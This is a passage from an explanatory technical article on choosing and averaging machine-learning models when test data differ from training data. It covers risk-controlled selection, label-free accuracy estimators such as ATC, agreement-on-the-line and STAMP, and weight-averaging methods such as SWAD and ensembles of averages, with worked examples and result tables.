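IRO appears to combine the strengths of ERM and EQRM, but its results, unlike theirs, assume an operator who sets λ to 0 for domains that resemble most of the training data and close to 1 for others. An operator with the same knowledge could instead keep both of the other models, using ERM when the new domain looks familiar and EQRM when it doesn't. This would have worked about as well in the study, where the better of the two was either more accurate than IRO or less than a point behind on each of the 11 test domains.

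The method also cannot extrapolate, a limitation it inherits from the superquantile. On standard Colored MNIST, where colour is the stronger predictor in both training domains, IRO scored 28.4%, about the same as ERM. Adding the V-REx variance penalty raised this to 71.4%, but the engineer must then decide in advance that the penalty is appropriate, and the method was meant to avoid that kind of commitment.

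Training also takes more computation, because every step needs gradients at many values of λ. The error in the estimated gradient falls only with the square root of the number of values, so halving it takes four times as many values and four times as much computation.

### Does this solve model selection?

Imprecise learning leaves the choice of λ to the operator, who has no more labelled data from the new hospital than the engineer had. The engineer still has to choose the learning rate, the stopping point and the measure of risk. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that operators may struggle to say how cautious they are, and that it is unclear how to match a particular domain to a value of λ.

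Letting the operator choose λ is useful when the operator knows something the engineer doesn't. A doctor may know that the hospital treats unusual patients, or that a missed diagnosis would be especially harmful there. It also helps when one model will serve many sites with different needs. An operator without such knowledge has no basis for choosing λ. Somebody also has to test each value of λ, because each is in effect a different model.

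Singh and colleagues give a theoretical reason not to fix the level of caution during training. They cite the statistician Peter Walley's argument that a probability distribution over distributions reduces to a single distribution. If so, assuming a distribution over domains, as quantile risk minimisation does, would amount to assuming that training and test data come from the same source. The argument works for average risk, because a model's average risk over domains equals its risk on a mixture of them. It works less well against quantiles, because two models with the same risk on the mixture can differ greatly in the share of domains where they fail badly.

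### Accepting only models that meet a limit

Some users can't say how to weigh typical cases against bad ones but know what they would accept, for example that 90% of data packets must arrive within 10 milliseconds. The learn-then-test procedure starts from such a requirement. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) describes the procedure and a version for quantiles.

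The user sets the limit, the quantile it applies to and an acceptable probability of error δ. For each of K candidates, the procedure uses labelled calibration data not used in training to test the hypothesis that the true quantile is above the limit. In the simplest version, it accepts a candidate only if the p-value is at most δ/K. With probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted candidate meets the limit. The procedure may accept no candidates.

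Farzaneh and Simeone applied it to 256 settings of a program that shares out capacity on a mobile network. When they required only the average delay to be below 10 milliseconds, the chosen setting met that limit but delayed more than a tenth of packets by over 10 milliseconds. Applying the limit to the 0.9-quantile of delay instead led them to a setting that met it and also had a lower average delay.

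Learn then test doesn't necessarily find a better model than ordinary validation. In the version for average risk, a candidate with a lower measured risk gets a lower p-value. So if any candidate passes, the one with the lowest measured risk does, and a developer who wants the lowest risk would have picked it anyway. The test is useful for showing when even the best candidate fails, or for producing a list of acceptable models to choose from on other grounds, such as speed.

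*Quantile Risk Control* (2022) makes a related guarantee more flexible by bounding the whole distribution of losses instead of one quantile. The same bound limits every quantile and superquantile, so a user can choose α after seeing the results and the limits still hold. To compare several models, the user divides the error probability by the number of models, as in learn then test.

These guarantees hold only if the new data resemble the calibration data. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026), which presents a method of the same kind, requires calibration and test losses to be independent draws from one distribution. A test on patients from five training hospitals can therefore certify a model for new patients at those hospitals, but not for patients at a sixth.

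To certify a model for new hospitals, the developer would have to sample hospitals at random and treat each hospital's risk as a single calibration value. Testing even ten candidates against a limit on the 0.9-quantile of these risks, with an error probability of 5%, would take labelled data from at least 51 hospitals outside the training set, by the same calculation as for Wilks' formula.

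## Predicting which model will do best without target labels

Most developers can't get labelled data from 51 hospitals, but many can get unlabelled data from the hospital where they plan to use the model. Each method for choosing a model with unlabelled data replaces the missing labels with an assumption about how the new data relate to the training data.

### Reweighting the validation data

The oldest method assumes covariate shift, which means that the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and label doesn't. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, estimate the risk on the target from labelled validation examples, giving more weight to those that are common in the target:

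estimated risk = (1/n) · Σ w(x_i) · ℓ(f(x_i), y_i), where w(x) = p_target(x) / p_train(x).

The estimate is provably almost exactly right on average if the developer knows the weights. Suppose 80% of the training slides have light staining and 20% have dark staining, and the new hospital has the opposite mix. Light slides then get a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and dark slides a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4.

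| Model | Error on light slides | Error on dark slides | Ordinary validation | Weighted validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 30% | 10% | 25% |
| B | 10% | 15% | 11% | 14% |

Ordinary validation picks A, while weighted validation picks B, which is better at the new hospital if covariate shift holds. But suppose the hospital also uses a new dark stain that causes B to misclassify some healthy tissue as tumour, so that B's error on dark slides there is 40%. B's overall error is then 34%, worse than A's 25%. The weighted estimates don't change, because all their labels come from the training hospitals.

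The method also fails when the weights become very large. If one training slide in 1,000 is dark, each dark slide gets a weight of 800. In a validation set of 1,000 slides, a single mistake on a dark slide then adds 80 percentage points to the estimated error. The set also has a 37% chance of containing no dark slides, in which case the estimates are about 1% for A and 2% for B, and the developer picks the wrong model. *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection* (2018) examines this kind of lopsided error in small samples. If the training hospitals have no dark slides, more validation data from them won't help.

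Sugiyama and colleagues first tested weighted validation on simulated data, fitting a straight line to a curve with training inputs centred on 1 and test inputs centred on 2. The average test error was 0.077 with weighted validation, 0.356 with ordinary validation and 0.069 with the best possible choice. The densities they used allow weights of up to 29, and by a standard approximation their 150 training points were only about as informative as 10 test points. On 14 sets of brain recordings from five people, weighted validation beat ordinary validation on three, by at most 1.3 points, and tied on the other 11.

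Estimating the density of images is much harder than estimating the density of a single number. You, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, avoid it by training a small classifier to tell training examples from target examples using the candidate model's internal features. If the classifier gives an example a probability g of coming from the target, its weight is

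w = (n_train / n_target) · g / (1 − g).

Deep embedded validation (DEV) also corrects for chance variation in the sample's weights. The weights should average 1. If a sample's average is higher, the weighted loss is probably too high, so DEV lowers it in proportion to the excess. *Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias* (2017) had already found that this type of correction led to better choices of settings.

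You and colleagues compared selection rules for a model that learns from computer-rendered images and has to classify photographs.

| How they picked the model | Accuracy on photographs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary validation | 66.36% |
| Weights from the features of a separate pretrained network | 54.72% |
| DEV without the correction | 70.22% |
| DEV | 72.42% |
| Labelled photographs | 72.55% |

In the second row, unstable weights led to the choice of a model almost 12 points worse than the one ordinary validation chose. DEV did well partly because the candidates had already trained on unlabelled photographs, which made their features similar in the two domains and kept the weights small. But DEV assumes that the relation between features and labels stays the same. This assumption can fail even under covariate shift, because a model's features may leave out information that affects the label.

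### Confidence thresholds

Other methods use the model's predictions on the target inputs. A classifier assigns a probability to each class, and the highest of these is its confidence. The simplest estimate of a model's accuracy is its average confidence, but models are often overconfident on unfamiliar data.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose average thresholded confidence (ATC), which has two steps:

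1. On held-out in-distribution data, find the threshold t for which the share of examples with confidence below t equals the model's error rate.
2. On the target, take the share of examples with confidence above t as the estimated accuracy.

Suppose a model is right on eight of ten validation images, and its confidences are 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.72, 0.60 and 0.55. A threshold of 0.65 puts two images below it, which matches the number of errors, though they don't have to be the two images the model got wrong. On ten target images the confidences are 0.97, 0.91, 0.88, 0.74, 0.70, 0.63, 0.61, 0.58, 0.55 and 0.52. Five are above 0.65, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 50%, while averaging the confidences gives 71%.

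ATC assumes that the threshold from familiar data still works on the target. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy for one network design. The version of ATC in the table uses entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, instead of the highest probability. Both methods first rescale the model's confidence using validation data.

| Shift | Average confidence | ATC |
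|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to newly collected photographs | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images from later years | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Same animal categories, new kinds of animal | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Same object categories, new kinds of object | 29.9 | 18.3 |

Garg and colleagues also prove that ATC is accurate in a simple problem with one perfectly reliable feature and one spurious feature, however much the spurious correlation changes. The proof assumes that the model gives the reliable feature some weight in the right direction. If the reliable feature's range shrinks in the target data, ATC overestimates accuracy.

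These experiments estimate one model's accuracy on many datasets, while a developer choosing a model compares many models on one dataset. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate tasks and compares 12 measures, including ATC, on both. The best measures generally combined confidence with dispersity, which is how evenly a model spreads its predictions over the classes. The strongest was the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values of the table of predicted probabilities), scaled so that its maximum is 1.

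The measure includes dispersity because models with very different predictions can have the same average confidence. With two classes and 100 images, a model that is certain every image belongs to class 1 has an average confidence of 1, as does a model that is certain half belong to class 1 and half to class 2. Their nuclear norms are 0.71 and 1, respectively, while a model that gives every image a 50% probability for each class scores 0.5. Confident predictions therefore score higher when they are balanced across classes, which is misleading if the target is very unbalanced. If 95% of the new hospital's patches are healthy, a good model should predict "healthy" nearly all the time. Deng and colleagues found the measure reliable under moderate imbalance but acknowledge that combined measures can perform poorly when imbalance is severe.

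Newer estimators use more information. *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's raw scores before the model converts them to probabilities. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that any estimate based only on the evaluated model's outputs becomes less reliable as the shift biases those outputs, so it adds a general-purpose model as a second source of evidence.

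### Agreement between models

The other candidates can also provide a second source of evidence. Two models' agreement is the share of inputs for which they predict the same class, so measuring it takes no labels. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that when the ID and OOD accuracies of neural networks lie close to a line, the ID and OOD agreements of pairs of networks lie close to nearly the same line. When the accuracies don't form a line, the agreements don't either. Their basic procedure has three steps:

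1. Measure the agreement of every pair of models on held-out ID data and on the unlabelled target data.
2. Apply the probit transform Φ⁻¹ to both and fit the line Φ⁻¹(OOD agreement) = a · Φ⁻¹(ID agreement) + b.
3. If the points lie close to the line, put each model's ID accuracy into the same equation to estimate its OOD accuracy.

For satellite images, a was 0.954 and b was −0.121. A model with 60% ID accuracy would therefore have an estimated OOD accuracy of 54.8%, while the line through the true accuracies gives 53.1%.

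With a positive slope, this procedure ranks the candidates exactly as ID accuracy does, so it can't improve the choice. Its use in selection is to check whether ordinary validation is trustworthy on the new data. A second version, ALine-D, can change the ranking because it also uses each model's own agreements on the target. For models f and g with ID accuracies A_f and A_g, it sets the average of their two transformed OOD accuracies equal to

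Φ⁻¹(OOD agreement) + a · [ (Φ⁻¹(A_f) + Φ⁻¹(A_g))/2 − Φ⁻¹(ID agreement) ].

Every pair gives one such equation, and with at least three models, least squares gives an estimate for each.

| Data | R² of the agreement line | Error of ALine-D (points) | Error of ATC (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| New version of ImageNet | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 |
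| Tumour slides | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 |

The low R² values correctly indicate that ID accuracy is a poor guide for the cameras and the slides. ATC has no equivalent indicator. But a developer who sees low R² values still has to choose a model, with estimates that are off by about five points on average.

Agreement between models can indicate their accuracy when they make different mistakes. If two models each have accuracy p on a two-class task and err independently, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 82% when p is 90% and 58% when p is 70%, so agreement falls as accuracy falls. But it is also 82% when p is 10%, so high agreement can't distinguish two good models from two that are usually wrong. Agreement is even less informative when the models make the same mistakes. For example, two models that use only colour to classify Colored MNIST agree on every test image and are wrong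 on 90% of them.

Independence doesn't explain why the two lines coincide, and Baek and colleagues call this unintuitive. The result held for pairs of neural networks with different architectures, but not for other kinds of model such as random forests, whose agreement line had a different slope and intercept.

Shared mistakes are a particular problem for fine-tuned foundation models (large models adapted with a little extra training), because every copy starts from the same weights. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compares three ways of making the copies differ. The table shows ALine-D's average error as a percentage of the true score.

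| What differed between copies | CLIP, corrupted photographs | Language models, questions about Amazon reviews | Language models, questions about Reddit posts | Language models, sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights of the last layer | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Order of the training data | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Subset of the training data | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

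Copies that differed only in their training data agreed almost as much on the new data as on familiar data, which makes the new data look easier than they are. For networks trained from scratch, however, Baek and colleagues obtained errors of only 2.2 and 3.6 points on two datasets using only checkpoints from one run. Long training from scratch probably moves a network much further than light fine-tuning does.

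A more direct rule is to pick the model closest to a consensus. *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging* (2026) builds reference labels for the target from the agreement of several checkpoints, then selects the checkpoint that matches them best, averaging over classes so that common ones don't dominate. This works if most of the checkpoints are right. But if most rely on the same spurious feature, the reference labels will reflect it, and the rule will reject a checkpoint that doesn't rely on it.

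### STAMP, a score that uses no target data

A developer who doesn't yet have unlabelled target inputs can still look at how a model treats related training images. Mahbub and Biswas, in *STAMP* (2026), start from the idea that a robust model should give similar outputs for images with the same meaning. They compute

STAMP = 1 − SV/AV,

where SV is the average squared distance between the model's outputs for matched pairs of images, and AV is the same average for random pairs. A score of 0 means that matched pairs differ as much as random ones, and a score near 1 means that they differ much less. For chest X-rays, the matched pairs are successive images of the same patient. For photographs, they are two images of the same class, so this version uses training labels. Each score takes 2,000 pairs of each kind.

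Dividing by AV matters because a model can be stable just by hardly reacting to anything. A CLIP-based classifier had an SV of 0.0024, less than half of ConvNeXt-B's 0.0051. But its AV was only 0.0064, compared with 0.0264 for ConvNeXt-B, so it scored lower, at 0.63 against 0.81.

Mahbub and Biswas ranked 44 models by their scores on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and compared this ranking with performance on four other collections. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical.

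| Test collection | STAMP | AUROC on labelled NIH data | ATC | Agreement on the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR | 0.855 | 0.861 | 0.448 | 0.234 |
| CheXpert | 0.851 | 0.869 | 0.442 | 0.413 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.844 | 0.887 | 0.402 | 0.357 |
| RSNA Pneumonia | 0.311 | 0.291 | 0.229 | 0.274 |
| Average | 0.715 | 0.727 | 0.380 | 0.320 |

STAMP clearly beat both methods that use target images, but ordinary validation on NIH labels did slightly better than STAMP on average. Mahbub and Biswas treat ordinary validation as a labelled reference rather than a competing method, although a developer who trained on NIH data would normally have those labels. The low correlation on RSNA, where pneumonia is the only class, rose to 0.663 when they computed STAMP from the pneumonia output alone.

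For 27 ImageNet models, the correlation was at least 0.905 on all five natural-image benchmarks. On Dollar Street, a set of household photographs from around the world, it was 0.940 for STAMP and 0.902 for ImageNet accuracy.

The better argument for STAMP is that it adds information to ordinary validation. On VinDr-CXR, the STAMP score's correlation with performance fell from 0.855 to 0.545 after controlling for NIH AUROC, and to 0.536 after also controlling for the number of parameters. Most models with a high STAMP score also had a high NIH AUROC, but among models with similar AUROCs, those with higher scores still tended to do better. The score could therefore help a developer choose between models with similar validation results.

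The prediction still depends on which pairs count as matched. If each pair is two X-rays of the same patient, the patient's sex will usually be the same in both, and the hospital often will be too, so a model that relies on either will look stable even if that feature predicts disease differently elsewhere.

### Ranking a varied pool and picking a winner

A high rank correlation is easier to get when the pool includes obviously weak models. The 44 X-ray models ranged from fully fine-tuned networks to frozen general-purpose models with a new last layer, and most of the frozen models had low STAMP scores. Among the 31 fine-tuned networks alone, the correlation was still 0.820, but those networks had many different architectures. Their scores fell between 0.754 and 0.805, so neighbouring models were on average less than 0.002 apart, while the standard deviation of a score across new draws of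 pairs was up to 0.004. Scoring every model on the same pairs cancels some of this noise, but successive checkpoints of one run would probably have even closer scores.

Even in a varied pool, a ranking that is good overall can still put a weak model near the top. DeiT-Base had the fourth-highest STAMP score of the 44 models, but Mahbub and Biswas report that its rank on VinDr-CXR was 20 places away, so it came 24th.

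*NEX* (2026) reports a similar gap for language models. It scores variants of the Qwen3 models by their internal activity on unlabelled problems, and 40 to 60 problems were enough to make a nearly optimal choice. The scores had an average correlation of 0.778 with accuracy across 20 combinations of model series and benchmark. But the method had a top-three hit in only 7 of the 20, and its first choice was on average 2.67 points less accurate than the best variant.

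Correlations are also hard to interpret when the pool of models is small. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranks six medical models using guessed labels and reports a correlation of 0.943 in every test where the models had first adapted to the task. With six models, that means exactly one pair of neighbours is swapped. Ranking by performance on labelled source data gave 0.829 in one of the tests, which could happen if a single model were two places out. The difference is too small to show that one rule is better.

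A method that estimates accuracy more closely can still pick a worse model, because errors affect the choice only when they differ between candidates. Suppose three models have true accuracies of 70%, 68% and 60%. A method that estimates 80%, 78% and 70% is ten points too high for every model but picks the best one. Another method, which estimates 68%, 69% and 60%, is off by only one point on average but picks the second best.

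### Why no label-free rule works for every shift

Garg and colleagues prove that, without restrictions on the model, its target accuracy can be determined only if the training distribution, the target inputs and the assumptions about the shift together allow only one relation between target inputs and labels. Otherwise, as with rules that use only training data, two cases that call for different models can produce identical evidence, so collecting more unlabelled data doesn't help.

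For example, suppose half of the patients in the training data are ill, and a test is positive for 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. At a new hospital, 74% of tests are positive. One candidate model predicts illness only when the test is positive, and the other always predicts illness.

| What stays the same at the new hospital | Share of patients who are ill | Accuracy of following the test | Accuracy of always predicting illness |
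|---|---|---|---|
| The chance of illness, given the test result (covariate shift) | 64% | 80% | 64% |
| The chance of each test result, given illness or health (label shift) | 90% | 80% | 90% |

The best model depends on which of these assumptions is true, and the test results at the new hospital are the same either way. Garg and colleagues use a similar example to show that no single method can be right under both assumptions.

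Colored MNIST shows what happens when the assumption is wrong. The table gives the results of applying several rules to the colour model and the shape model, assuming unlimited data, equal-sized training domains and models calibrated in training.

| Rule | Colour model | Shape model |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated accuracy, importance weights from the whole image | 74% | 53% |
| Estimated accuracy, importance weights from each model's own features | 85% | 75% |
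| Estimated accuracy, average confidence | 85% | 75% |
| STAMP, with pairs from the same class | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| True test accuracy | 10% | 75% |

All four rules pick the colour model. Weighting by the whole image gives more weight to images on which colour and shape conflict, which make up 70% of the test images but only 32.5% of the training images. The weighted estimate still favours the colour model because colour is right in 65% of the training conflicts. Each model's own features have the same distribution in the test domain as in training, so weights and confidence based on them don't change.

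Using the test images better would not solve this, because the same images could have labels that colour predicts correctly 85% of the time and shape only 21% of the time. The colour model would then be the right choice.

The developer can use the unlabelled images to decide which ones to label. The two models differ in accuracy only because of images on which they disagree, and the shape model is right on 96% of those. If the developer labelled five of those images, chosen at random, and picked the model that was right more often, the choice would be correct more than 99.9% of the time.

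## Averaging models instead of choosing one

A developer who can't label even a few target images can combine the candidates instead of choosing between them. This is most useful when candidates perform similarly on familiar data but differently on new data, as models that differ only in their random seed often do. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8% on familiar data, but from 0.0% to 66.2% on sentence pairs with subject and object swapped. In these pairs, the model had to recognise, for example, that a doctor visiting a lawyer doesn't imply the lawyer visiting the doctor.

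The accuracy of larger models also varies with the random seed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing only the seed moved the accuracy of a fine-tuned 35-billion-parameter model by 7.7 points, more than any change to the data or training recipe in the study.

Checkpoints from a single run also differ in OOD accuracy. In *Ensemble of Averages*, Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2021) tracked ID and OOD accuracy during training on TerraIncognita, the wildlife-camera dataset. ID accuracy hardly changed between checkpoints, while OOD accuracy varied widely. The rank correlation between the two within a run averaged between 0.03 and 0.30, depending on which camera location they held out. Picking the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy was therefore not much better than picking one at random.

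Choosing the random seed with the best validation score may not help much, even on data from the training distribution. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) covers 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the smaller version of BERT. The 15% of runs with the best validation scores beat the average run by only 0.09 points on the test set, though validation scores were more informative for the larger version.

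### Why an average varies less than its members

Suppose four models predict a quantity whose true value is 10, and their predictions are 7, 9, 13 and 15. Their squared errors are 9, 1, 9 and 25, with a mean of 11. The average of the four predictions is 11, which has a squared error of 1. The difference of 10 between these two errors is the variance of the predictions around their average, so averaging removes the part of the error that comes from disagreement. Here the average does as well as the best model, and the developer doesn't need to know which model that is.

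Now suppose the models share a mistake that raises all four predictions by 5. The mean squared error of the individual models is then 46, and the squared error of their average prediction is 36. Averaging still reduces the error by 10, but it doesn't remove the shared mistake, and the best single model has a squared error of only 4.

Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use the general version of this calculation. For M models from the same random training procedure, the expected squared error of their average prediction is

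bias² + variance/M + ((M − 1)/M) · covariance.

The bias is the error that would remain after averaging every model the procedure could produce. The covariance measures how much two models err in the same direction. The table gives the last two terms together when the variance of a single model is 10.

| Number of models | Uncorrelated models | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
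| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 9.25 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 5.25 | 9.05 |
| 60 | 0.17 | 5.08 | 9.02 |

Averaging four uncorrelated models works better than averaging 60 highly correlated ones. Checkpoints from one training run tend to make similar mistakes, while models from separate runs with different seeds and settings differ more.

### Averaging weights instead of predictions

An ensemble averages its members' predictions, so every member has to process each new input. Weight averaging instead takes the mean of each weight across the models, which produces a single network that needs no more computation to run than one member. If the members' weights are close together, this network's output is nearly the same as the ensemble's, because the first-order differences cancel and the remaining gap shrinks with the square of the distance between the weights.

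Averaging weights that are far apart can produce a useless model. For example, a small network that outputs max(0, a·x) + max(0, b·x) computes the absolute value of x when a = 1 and b = −1, and also when a = −1 and b = 1. Averaging these two sets of weights gives a = b = 0, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input. Averaging the two networks' predictions would still give the absolute value of x.

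Weight averaging therefore needs models in one low-loss region, where the loss stays low along the straight line between any two of them. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network with similar settings usually meet this condition. Ramé and colleagues found that the average could do worse than its members when the settings were extreme or the last layers started from different random weights. For models without a shared starting point, the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that match up the hidden units before averaging. In the tiny network, this would mean swapping a and b in one of the two copies.

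A shared starting point isn't always enough for weight averaging to work. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work found that McCoy and colleagues' 100 models fell into two separate low-loss regions, one containing models that used grammar and the other containing models that relied on which words the two sentences shared. Averaging weights across the two groups could give a poor model, and averaging only the models that relied on shared words would probably preserve that shortcut.

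### SWAD

Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*, average the weights from every step of one stretch of a training run. They use the validation loss on the training domains to decide where the stretch starts and stops:

1. Start at the first evaluation whose loss is the lowest of three in a row, counting itself and the next two.
2. Stop at the first of six evaluations in a row whose losses all exceed the starting loss by a set factor, which is 1.2 for VLCS and 1.3 for the other datasets.

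Suppose the losses, measured every 100 steps from step 100, are 0.60, 0.45, 0.40, 0.42, 0.41, 0.43, 0.50, 0.53, 0.54, 0.55, 0.57, 0.60 and 0.62. Averaging starts at step 300, where the loss is 0.40. With a factor of 1.3 the limit is 0.52, and the last six losses are all above it, so averaging stops at step 800.

On the five DomainBed photograph and drawing datasets, SWAD averaged 66.9% accuracy, compared with 63.3% for the published ERM results and 64.2% for Cha and colleagues' own ERM runs. The second comparison is fairer because both methods trained for the same number of steps, although their searches over settings differed. On one dataset, that number was three times the published one. Adding SWAD to CORAL raised CORAL's average from 64.5% to 67.3%.

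Cha and colleagues describe SWAD as free of model selection, but they used validation data to set the two waiting periods and the factor. They also tried choosing the start and stop that gave the best ID validation accuracy, but average OOD accuracy on PACS and VLCS was slightly lower, at 82.4% compared with 83.0% for the simpler rule. Always averaging the last 1,000 steps gave 81.7%.

Liu and colleagues tested a version that averages only saved checkpoints, using 180 runs on OfficeHome. It reached 62.6% accuracy, against 60.9% for the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. Their networks used batch normalisation, which rescales internal signals using stored statistics. The old statistics didn't fit the averaged weights, and accuracy was only 48.4% until they recalculated the statistics from the training data.

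Researchers disagree about why this kind of averaging works. Cha and colleagues credit flat minima, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. They prove that the target loss is at most the worst training loss near the chosen weights, plus a measure of the distance between domains and a sampling term. Ramé and colleagues object that flatness does not reduce the distance between domains, and credit lower variance instead. One of Cha and colleagues' results fits this view. Used alone, SAM, a training method designed to find flat minima, did better than the published ERM results, but adding it to SWAD lowered accuracy from 66.9% to 65.5%. Cha and colleagues suspect that SAM made the averaged models too similar.

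### Ensemble of Averages

Arpit and colleagues simplify the averaging by starting at step 100 and continuing to the end of training. At step t, the averaged weights are

θ̄_t = (θ_100 + θ_101 + … + θ_t)/(t − 99),

where θ_t stands for the ordinary weights at that step. Training continues from the ordinary weights, while validation and prediction use the averaged ones. The developer still chooses a checkpoint by validation accuracy, but from a much smoother sequence. The early start isn't entirely independent of test data, since Arpit and colleagues settled on it partly because later starts lowered OOD accuracy on PACS and TerraIncognita.

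The table shows how well ID accuracy ranked checkpoints by OOD accuracy, with and without averaging. Each value is the mean rank correlation over a dataset's test domains, for single runs or for ensembles of six runs.

| Dataset | Single run | Single run, averaged weights | Ensemble | Ensemble, averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| VLCS | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
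| OfficeHome | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| TerraIncognita | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| DomainNet | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

For single runs, the correlation rose on 19 of the 22 test domains. The clearest exception was PACS's photographs, where it fell from 0.09 to −0.38, so checkpoints with better validation accuracy tended to do worse on the photographs. The drop mattered little, because averaging still raised accuracy there from 94.8% to 97.6%.

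These correlations probably overstate how much averaging improves model selection. Averaging smooths both accuracy curves, and if both rise steadily through training, their correlation will be close to 1 even when the later checkpoints hardly differ.

Even with averaging within each run, validation accuracy on PACS and TerraIncognita remained a poor guide to which of several independent runs would do best OOD. Arpit and colleagues therefore use all the runs. They train six models with different seeds, settings and validation splits, take the averaged checkpoint with the best validation accuracy from each run, and average the six models' outputs. They call the result an ensemble of averages.

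| Pretrained network | ERM | Ensemble of six | Averaged weights, one run | Ensemble of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.0% | 66.8% | 66.5% | 68.0% |
| ResNeXt-50, pretrained on a billion images | 67.7% | 71.1% | 71.6% | 72.7% |
| RegNetY-16GF, pretrained on 3.6 billion images | 70.6% | 74.7% | 75.6% | 76.6% |

These are average OOD accuracies over the five datasets. Most of the gain comes from averaging weights within one run, which adds almost no computation to training. The ensemble adds 1 to 1.5 points but takes six times as much computation, both in training and in use. Accuracy fell on some domains. For example, averaging weights with ResNeXt-50 lowered accuracy on one VLCS domain from 67.8% to 63.3%.

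### Averaging separate runs

Ramé and colleagues average the weights of models from separate training runs, which draws on the variety of those runs but takes only as much compute to run as one network. Every run starts from the same weights and uses slightly different settings. The uniform version averages all the finished models. The greedy version ranks them by validation accuracy and adds each one only if the average's validation accuracy doesn't fall. The table gives average OOD accuracy on the same five datasets.

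| Method | Last layer starts from random weights | Last layer trained first |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, best of 20 runs by validation | 64.6% | 65.6% |
| Ensemble of 20 runs | 67.1% | 67.2% |
| Weight average of 20 runs, uniform | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Weight average of up to 20 runs, greedy | 67.0% | 67.5% |
| Weight average of 60 runs, uniform | 67.1% | 68.0% |

A developer who has already searched over 20 settings can gain about two points by averaging the resulting models instead of keeping one. The models can come from different training methods. With OfficeHome's art images as the unseen domain, averaging 20 ERM runs gave 67.3%, while averaging a mixture of ERM, Mixup and CORAL runs gave 68.4%.

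Averaging still requires some selection of runs, because bad ones can make the averaged model worse. On TerraIncognita with a randomly initialised last layer, the uniform average reached 48.9% accuracy and the greedy one 50.5%.

### When the members share a mistake

If all the models rely on the same spurious feature, their average does too. Ramé and colleagues show this on Colored MNIST, in the domain where colour usually indicates the wrong label.

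| Method | Training-domain validation | Oracle validation |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.3% | 21.5% |
| Averaged weights, one run | 10.0% | 10.2% |
| Ensemble of 20 runs | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Weight average of 20 runs, uniform | 10.6% | 10.6% |

The oracle column shows that at least some ERM models relied less on colour than others. Averaging them with the rest lost that advantage.

Combining models can reduce accuracy if most of them are wrong, because the many bad models outvote the few good ones. Suppose 11 models vote on a two-class question, each with an independent 60% chance of being right. The majority is right 75% of the time. If each model has only a 40% chance, the majority is right 25% of the time.

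Ramé and colleagues link the benefit of averaging to the type of shift. When the inputs are of a new kind, training only loosely constrains the models' predictions on them, so the models disagree and averaging helps. When the relation between input and label changes, the models tend to make the same errors, so averaging helps less. They note that the five datasets above mostly have the first kind of shift, so the gains there are weak evidence that averaging would help on a target where a spurious feature reverses.

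### Merging large pretrained models

Developers of large models often merge separately fine-tuned copies by averaging their weights. *Merging Smarter, Generalizing Better* (2025) compares merged image models with the individual fine-tuned copies on the tasks used for fine-tuning and on 13 other datasets.

| Model | Fine-tuning tasks | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no fine-tuning | 70.9% | 67.8% |
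| Individually fine-tuned | 94.3% | 65.6% |
| Weight average | 85.2% | 68.2% |

Averaging recovered the OOD accuracy lost in fine-tuning, but ended only 0.4 points above the pretrained model and lost nine points on the fine-tuning tasks. Here the developer does face a trade-off between accuracy on familiar data and on new data. The merging method also matters. Task Arithmetic, which adds up the weight changes from each fine-tuning run, scored 67.0% on the other datasets, below the pretrained model. In *Bridging Domains through Subspace-Aware Model Merging* (2026), Task Arithmetic was the only method tested that did not beat the pretrained model OOD, and merged models did better than ensembles.

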